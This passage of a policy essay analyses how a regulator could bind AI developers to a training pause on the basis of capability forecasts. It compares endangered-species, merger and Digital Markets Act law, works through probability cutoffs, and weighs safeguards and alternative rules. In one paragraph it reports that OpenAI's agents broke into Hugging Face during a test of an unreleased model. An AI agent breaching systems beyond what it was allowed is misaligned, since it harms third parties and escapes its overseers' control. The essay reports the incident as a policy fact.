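The Commission doesn't appear to have ever used the clause. By the end of 2025 it had designated seven companies, none as emerging gatekeepers. Its April 2024 decision on iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, came closest. iPadOS had slightly too few users to meet the ordinary threshold, and the Commission took into account that the number would probably rise. But it also found that iPadOS was already an important gateway, and it imposed the full set of duties.

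The clause may be unused because a company growing fast enough to cause concern could already meet the ordinary test after a year's investigation, and the Commission can then impose every duty with less argument. No EU court has had to decide how much evidence "foreseeably" requires. The clause is a useful model for writing a proportionate law, but it provides no evidence that such a law works.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

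The table compares how the three laws treat a forecast.

| | Endangered Species Act (threatened species) | US merger law (potential competition) | Digital Markets Act (emerging gatekeepers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead | As far as predictions are reasonably reliable; courts have accepted 45 years and about 83 | The near future | The "near future", undefined |
| How sure | "Likely", with no number | Reasonable probability, which is more than an even chance | "Foreseeable", undefined |
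| Who decides | The agency, with lenient review by a court | A judge, if the government wants to block the deal | The Commission, with review by the EU courts |
| What it restricts | Whatever the agency writes for that species | One purchase | Up to nine kinds of conduct |
| Review | Every five years | None | At least every three years |

The duty to publish methods would work well for AI. A regulator could publish its forecasting formula, its assumptions about the pace of progress and its record of past errors, and reply in writing to objections, as the Fish and Wildlife Service did in a 45-page reply to Alaska about the polar bear. Much of the data on a developer's next model would have to stay confidential, but the Meta case shows that a court can handle confidential data. Judge Davila filed his order under seal, and the public version omits passages about Meta's plans. With similar redactions,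 rivals would see how the regulator reasons without learning what B intends to build.

An AI pause could also scale duties to the certainty of the forecast. Both the species law and the Digital Markets Act impose less when the harm is only predicted. In the running example, D has an 8% chance of crossing within 6 months, and the regulator might ask it only for notice of its training plans. C, at 28%, might also have to accept evaluators and tests on checkpoints. The regulator would halt only B's planned run. If C were wrongly included, it would lose some staff time rather than months of work. The regulator would also have better information about C, which it would need if C's forecast rose.

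The Endangered Species Act requires a review at least every five years and the Digital Markets Act at least every three, which suits sea ice and market positions because they change slowly. A single training run can completely change a developer's forecast, so an AI regulator would need to review it every month or two and lift the restrictions if the forecast fell below the cutoff.

AI forecasters have a far shorter record to learn from than the species forecasters had. When the agency made its decision, scientists had studied polar bear populations since the early 1970s, and satellites had measured Arctic sea ice for almost 30 years. Even so, the ice was melting about 30 years ahead of the average model's forecast. In AI, only one company has publicly confirmed reaching the Critical level for hacking, and one case is not enough to calculate how long followers usually take.

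Listing the polar bear doesn't change how fast sea ice melts, but a company that expects an order can change its plans or hide its progress. Merger law is a closer comparison, because companies know that their internal documents may end up in court and can write them accordingly. Judge Davila dealt with this partly by considering what Meta was able to do as well as what its staff had written. An AI regulator could do the same by giving more weight to checkpoints and chip contracts than to the developer's own forecasts.

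## Is it fair to bind a developer on a forecast, and what safeguards would help

Even with a good forecast, a pause will sometimes stop a company that would not have crossed the threshold. In the worked example, B has a 79% chance of crossing within 6 months, so an order against it would be needless about one time in five. Orders against C (28%) and D (8%) would probably be mistakes. The fairness of forward-looking coverage depends mostly on whether those mistakes are worth making and who bears the losses.

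### Stopping a company that has done nothing dangerous

B can object that it has built nothing dangerous and that A has. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a version of this objection in a 13 September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop asking for evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products cause, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

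Under product liability, a company pays only for harm that has happened, so a mistaken forecast can't make it liable. But liability is poorly suited to the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, and compensation can't recover stolen model weights or bring back people killed in an attack.

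Waiting for an incident has a similar weakness. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue from the same events that a law covering only released models applies too late. Their argument justifies supervising training and testing, but it is weaker support for halting B's planned run, because the models that caused the breach already existed.

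Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer B a better answer, though the paper isn't about pauses. They want the law to regulate large AI developers as companies, with less emphasis on particular models. They compare these developers to banks, which regulators supervise continuously because one bad decision inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a finished drug doesn't change. AI development is more like banking, since a company's security, staff vetting and research methods can be dangerous whatever the properties of any one model. On this view, B takes on duties because it has become a large developer, not as a punishment.

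Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or "plans to spend" that much in the current one. The planned-spending test is already a mild form of forward-looking coverage, because it uses the company's own budget as the forecast. They also warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them.

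But a regulator can't use a spending test to decide whom to halt, because B, C and D might all spend more than $1 billion, and the test would treat them alike even though B is ten times as likely as D to cross the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the duties should be, from disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear plants. Their approach is a good basis for requiring notice and evaluators from every large developer, including those that have done nothing wrong, but halting a developer still requires evidence about that particular company.

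### Who gains when everyone stops

If an order freezes A and B together, A keeps its 4-month lead, so A's competitors have reason to suspect its motives. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI want antitrust exemptions "so you can form a cartel" and calls their requests a possible bid for regulatory capture. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims the institutions such rules would rely on have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Sacks makes the same complaint about METR.

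In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock makes almost the opposite charge, that Anthropic's lobbying fits a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible. The only federal bill it had promoted was its own weak draft. Both charges could be true if Anthropic wanted light rules for itself and heavy ones for others, but a company trying to freeze its rivals would probably have asked for a stronger power than the draft contained.

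An order against B helps A whatever A's motives are, so it is safer to assume they are bad. The regulator should choose the evaluators and check A's finding independently, and A should have no say in when the pause ends.

A pause that binds only A is also unfair, this time to the company that told the truth. By reporting its finding, A would lose its lead and give the public less delay than the pause was meant to bring. A also can't assume that its rivals will be as careful. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. That is one case from a different industry, but it is a reason to doubt that a follower will be careful just because the leader has been.

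Sacks replies that the leaders can simply slow down, because customers already reward reliable models and companies already face lawsuits over dangerous ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at times held back without a law requiring it, which partly supports him. But other companies carried on, so voluntary restraint doesn't settle what to do about B.

Defenders of coverage can also say that the restraint is temporary and the same for everyone, but only its length is the same. Google could move its chips to its cloud business for half a year, while a younger company might have promised investors a model by spring and have little else to sell. If C would not have crossed the threshold anyway, pausing it would take as much of its time as B's and prevent nothing. Equal treatment is a good argument for including B, which is close enough to undo the pause, but a weak one for including D.

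### Smaller companies and foreign rivals

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in response to Amodei's September essay that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everybody, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He said a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. A public regulator acting under a statute would address much of that complaint, because the companies would no longer write the rules.

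Smaller developers face a second problem. The regulator will know less about a young company than about Google, so its forecast for that company will be more uncertain. When a company will probably not reach the threshold within the horizon, as with C and D, more uncertainty raises its estimated chance of doing so, even though the company may have done nothing except publish less.

A spending floor like Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion would protect most small companies, including startups, and let a regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies they thought were at the frontier in 2025. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. The floor would miss a company that used distillation to reach the threshold while spending less than the floor. Ball and Ramakrishnan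 admit that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem because an American order can't bind them. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If a Chinese developer would cross the threshold in month 5, halting the American developers B and C for 6 months would secure only 5 months of delay, and the American companies would have grounds to complain about the last month. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, and that Chinese leaders might choose to slow down too because they also want AI to be safe. It adds that slowing down while rapidly improving security might leave the United States further ahead, since there would be less for China to steal.

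These replies work for a short pause but weaken as it lengthens. They also suggest that the law could require the regulator to review the order as soon as a foreign developer crosses the threshold, and to lift it unless another dangerous model at home would add a risk of its own.

### Officials who dislike a company

Bullock worries that a president could use a shutdown power against a company he dislikes. Forecasts make this worry more serious, because an official can change the result by changing an assumption that looks technical. C's chance of crossing the threshold ranges from 28% to 76% depending on how much the regulator thinks progress has sped up, so an official who wanted to stop C could pick a defensible assumption that made the estimate high enough to do so.

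The AI Futures Project thinks that rules based on risk assessments are more open to this kind of abuse than limits on computing power, which would apply to every frontier company equally. A rule based on a forecast falls somewhere in between. If the regulator publishes its formula and its assumption about pace before any pause begins, and uses the same ones for every company, it can still be wrong about C, but it would be hard to skew the forecast deliberately.

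Leaving the power out of the law wouldn't remove the danger. Mowshowitz says the government already halts models first and argues later, citing its action over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He calls that action "terrible" and "ad hoc" and blames it for lasting damage to relations with allies. He would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

### Setting the probability cutoff

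Suppose C's chance of crossing within the horizon is p. If the regulator covers C, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has made a wrongful inclusion, which costs I. If it leaves C out, there is a chance of p that it has made a wrongful omission, which costs O. Covering C is the better choice when the expected cost of leaving it out is higher:

p × O > (1 − p) × I

Rearranging this gives the probability cutoff:

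p > I / (I + O)

The cutoff depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the cutoff is 1/2. If wrongly leaving out a developer is four times as bad as wrongly binding one, it is 1/5, and if it is nineteen times as bad, it is 1/20. The table applies these cutoffs to B, C and D, and adds up the chances of each kind of mistake.

| Cost of an omission compared with an inclusion | Cutoff | Covered | Expected wrongful inclusions | Expected wrongful omissions |
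|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | B | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 times | 20% | B and C | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 19 times | 5% | B, C and D | 1.85 | 0 |

At the lowest cutoff, the regulator should expect to halt three companies, nearly two of them needlessly. The case for covering B is fairly robust, because it holds unless a needless halt is nearly four times as bad as a missed crossing. The regulator should cover C only if it thinks a missed crossing is at least 2.6 times as bad as a needless halt, and D only if it thinks a missed crossing is at least about 11.5 times as bad.

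The forecast can matter as much as how the regulator weighs wrongly omitting a developer against wrongly binding one. If the regulator allows for a possible doubling in the pace of progress, C's chance rises to 54% and D's to 29%. It should then cover C even if the two errors are equally bad, which puts the cutoff at 50%, and D if an omission is four times as bad, which puts it at 20%. A 3-point error in B's score could free B under the 50% cutoff but not under the 20% one.

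The formula also treats each company separately, which isn't quite right. If a foreign developer will cross the threshold in month 5 whatever happens, leaving B out of the pause loses at most a month of delay. That is a small loss if only the first dangerous model matters, but a larger one if each model adds its own risk.

### Why the cost ratio is a political judgement

Forecasters cannot calculate the ratio from data. Suppose that halting C needlessly would cost $1 billion, and that a dangerous model in C's hands would add a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected costs are equal, so the cutoff is 50%. If the chance of catastrophe is 4%, the ratio is 4, the cutoff falls to 20%, and the regulator should cover C. If the chance is 0.1%, the cutoff rises to about 91%, and the regulator should not cover even B. Informed people disagree about that chance by much more than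 a factor of ten.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation, and thinks a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time. Sacks is near the opposite end of the dispute. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

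A needless halt and a missed crossing also harm different people. A needless halt hurts C's staff, investors and customers, and also patients if it delays the medical advances that Amodei expects from AI. A missed crossing hurts the whole public, including people in other countries who can't vote on the matter. Elected legislators should decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's. Existing legal standards already contain such a choice, though nobody states it as a number. A court that requires better than even odds before it blocks a merger treats wrongly blocking one as at least as bad as wrongly allowing one.

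Legislators could write the cutoff into the statute and leave the regulator to estimate the probability. With a 20% cutoff, voters could see that Congress considers one missed crossing as bad as four needless halts, and they could object to that. Putting the cutoff in the statute would also prevent forecasters from changing it when they don't like which company it covers.

### Safeguards and what they cost

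The most basic safeguard is to give B notice and a chance to rebut the forecast. B may know that it has cancelled the run, or that it lacks the training tasks needed to produce the dangerous ability. But a 30-day rebuttal period would use up a quarter of B's 4 months, and B could rush to start the run during that time. The law could bar B from starting or enlarging a run while it makes its case, and limit the hearing to two weeks, so that B would lose only those two weeks if its challenge succeeded.

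Companies will bring only the evidence that lowers their forecasts, so a regulator that accepts whatever it can't refute will end up with forecasts that are too low. The regulator could require any company that disputes its forecast to show evaluators its schedule and checkpoints. Amodei's principles would also give companies some protection by letting the government block models only through a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air.

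The duties can also rise with the probability, and the same formula gives the cutoff for each one. Suppose the ratio stays at 4, and placing evaluators inside a company burdens it a tenth as much as a halt and prevents half of the harm from a missed crossing. The cutoff for evaluators is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 5%. D, at 8%, would get evaluators, while B and C would have to stop. Even if a missed crossing were only as bad as an unnecessary halt, the cutoff for evaluators would be about 17%, which would still cover C. This arrangement would create more boundaries to argue over, and a company at 21% would fight hard to be put at 19%. Evaluators are also scarce, and the regulator would need a team like METR's at every company at once.

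A limit on scale-up would be gentler than a halt. B could go on serving customers, repairing faults and training models, as long as no run used more computing power than its largest run so far. Wrongly including B would then do much less harm. But the limit would have to count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, or it would leave open the most obvious route to the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some difficulties in counting, such as whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

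Better methods would weaken the limit too. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a run six months from now would match one twice its size today. At MIRI's lower figure of 16-fold, it would match one four times its size. A limit on scale-up therefore suits C, which is well short of the threshold, but is too weak for B.

Without an expiry date, a temporary order can become open-ended, because lifting it may depend on a condition that nobody knows how to satisfy. Mowshowitz notes that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. It would be easy to argue for years about whether safeguards were adequate. An order that lapses after 6 months unless the regulator makes a fresh finding avoids this problem. The drawback is that companies know the date, so they can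 save up data and ideas, and all of them will restart at once.

The order against B could end before the pause does. If B makes no progress while halted, it remains about 4 months from the threshold, so its chance of crossing before the pause ends, if released, falls as the end approaches. The same formula gives a 28% chance with 3 months left and 8% with 2 months left. With a 20% cutoff, the regulator could release B after about 3.4 months. B would then most likely cross in month 7.4, after the pause, and A's lead would shrink from 4 months to about 1.4. Releasing B early would weaken the charge that the pause exists to protect A, but it would also leave monitors less time to notice if B went faster than agreed.

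People disagree most about court review. Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, defended his company's draft bill by saying that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, so a court should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that the power could never be used. He compared this to urgent action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that the halt should come before the argument, because frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, and that even workplace inspectors can get a temporary order from a judge without notifying the employer.

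Court review before the order takes effect protects B from a mistaken halt, but B could cross the threshold before the court rules, as the six-month wait for the Meta ruling suggests. Review afterwards protects the public, but a mistaken order would harm B until the court rules. On balance, review afterwards is better for a company as close as B, provided that the order lapses unless the government proves its case within, say, 30 days. C is further from the threshold, so the regulator could go to court before halting it.

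Courts are less useful against private threats. An official who privately tells a company that its forecast is rising may get what he wants without issuing anything a judge could review. Publishing each company's forecast on a fixed schedule would make such threats less credible, but it would also let competitors see which companies were close to the threshold.

### Rules that need no forecast

All of these safeguards are meant to limit the damage from a bad forecast. A regulator could instead apply one rule to every large developer, which would avoid predicting who will cross the threshold. Four such rules have serious support or obvious appeal. The table uses the running example's figures to estimate when B and C would cross if each rule applied for the 6 months of the pause.

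| Rule | B crosses | C crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast-based halt with a 20% cutoff, for comparison | Month 10 | Month 14 |
| Stop at a checkpoint test | Month 9.4 | Month 9.4 |
| Fixed shares of computing power | Month 7.3 | Month 11.3 |
| AI research only with models at least 9 months old | Month 6.3 at the latest | Month 10.3 at the latest |
| Waiting period for every new model | Month 4, or a little later | Month 8, or a little later |

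A checkpoint stop would let followers train until a test showed that they were within a set margin of the threshold. The margin would allow for errors in the test and for progress before the next one. With monthly tests, a 3-point error and a pace of 15 points a year, it would be 3 + 1.25, or 4.25 points. B starts 5 points below the threshold, so it would have to stop after about 18 days. C starts 10 points below and could train for 4.6 months. By the end of the pause, C would lose about 1.4 months of training, instead of 6 under the forecast-based halt. If progress sped up, C would reach the margin and stop sooner, without the regulator having to predict the change.

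Stopping B on evidence from its own model also answers most of the complaint that B has done nothing dangerous. But the margin still depends on a small forecast of how much a model can gain in a month, and post-training can add a lot quickly. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares rules of this general type to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A stopped checkpoint is also more dangerous than an unbuilt model, because someone could steal it and finish the training.

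Westover mainly criticizes a stricter rule, under which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe before it continues. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve. A checkpoint test avoids this problem while the pause lasts, because it measures only what a model can do. The problem returns when the regulator has to decide whether B can safely resume.

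The AI Futures Project has proposed that every frontier company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, publishing the results and code with some exceptions. Companies would have no incentive to disguise ordinary research as safety work, because competitors could use whatever they published. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable, and the project assumes that the safety work would add as much capability as another 5%. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, cutting the effective research share from 50% to 10% would slow progress to about 45% of its normal speed, and B would stay below the threshold until after the pause.

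Officials could not easily turn this rule against one company, because auditors would check the same percentages everywhere. Cheating would also be easier to prove than a bad judgement about risk. But equal shares would burden companies unequally. Google has enough customers to keep 70% of its chips busy, while a young laboratory with few customers might have to leave most of its chips idle. The leader would also keep its advantage if it had the most chips, since 5% of a large stock is more than 5% of a small one. According to the project itself, most of the extra time from fixed shares would come at lower levels of capability, when time is less valuable.

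Its other proposal would let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model finished training at least 9 months earlier. This would slow companies that depend heavily on their own newest models. If B depended on AI help as much as METR thinks Anthropic does, losing that help entirely would cut B's speed by about 38%. The true effect would be smaller because older models would still help somewhat. One advantage is that the rule would slow companies most if AI is speeding up research a lot, and hardly at all if the sceptics are right. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and a company could dispute that for nearly any use of a coding assistant.

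Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also treat every company alike. He compares it to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. But the wait would barely delay B's crossing, because it starts only once a company has a new model. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

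These rules spread the burden across developers, so a forecast can no longer single out the wrong company. Under fixed shares, though, D would give up as much of its research as B would, despite having an 8% chance of crossing. The checkpoint stop is the most attractive of the four for a pause of a few months because D could train throughout without reaching the margin. It requires the regulator to have testers inside B from the first day and a test that measures the dangerous ability itself.
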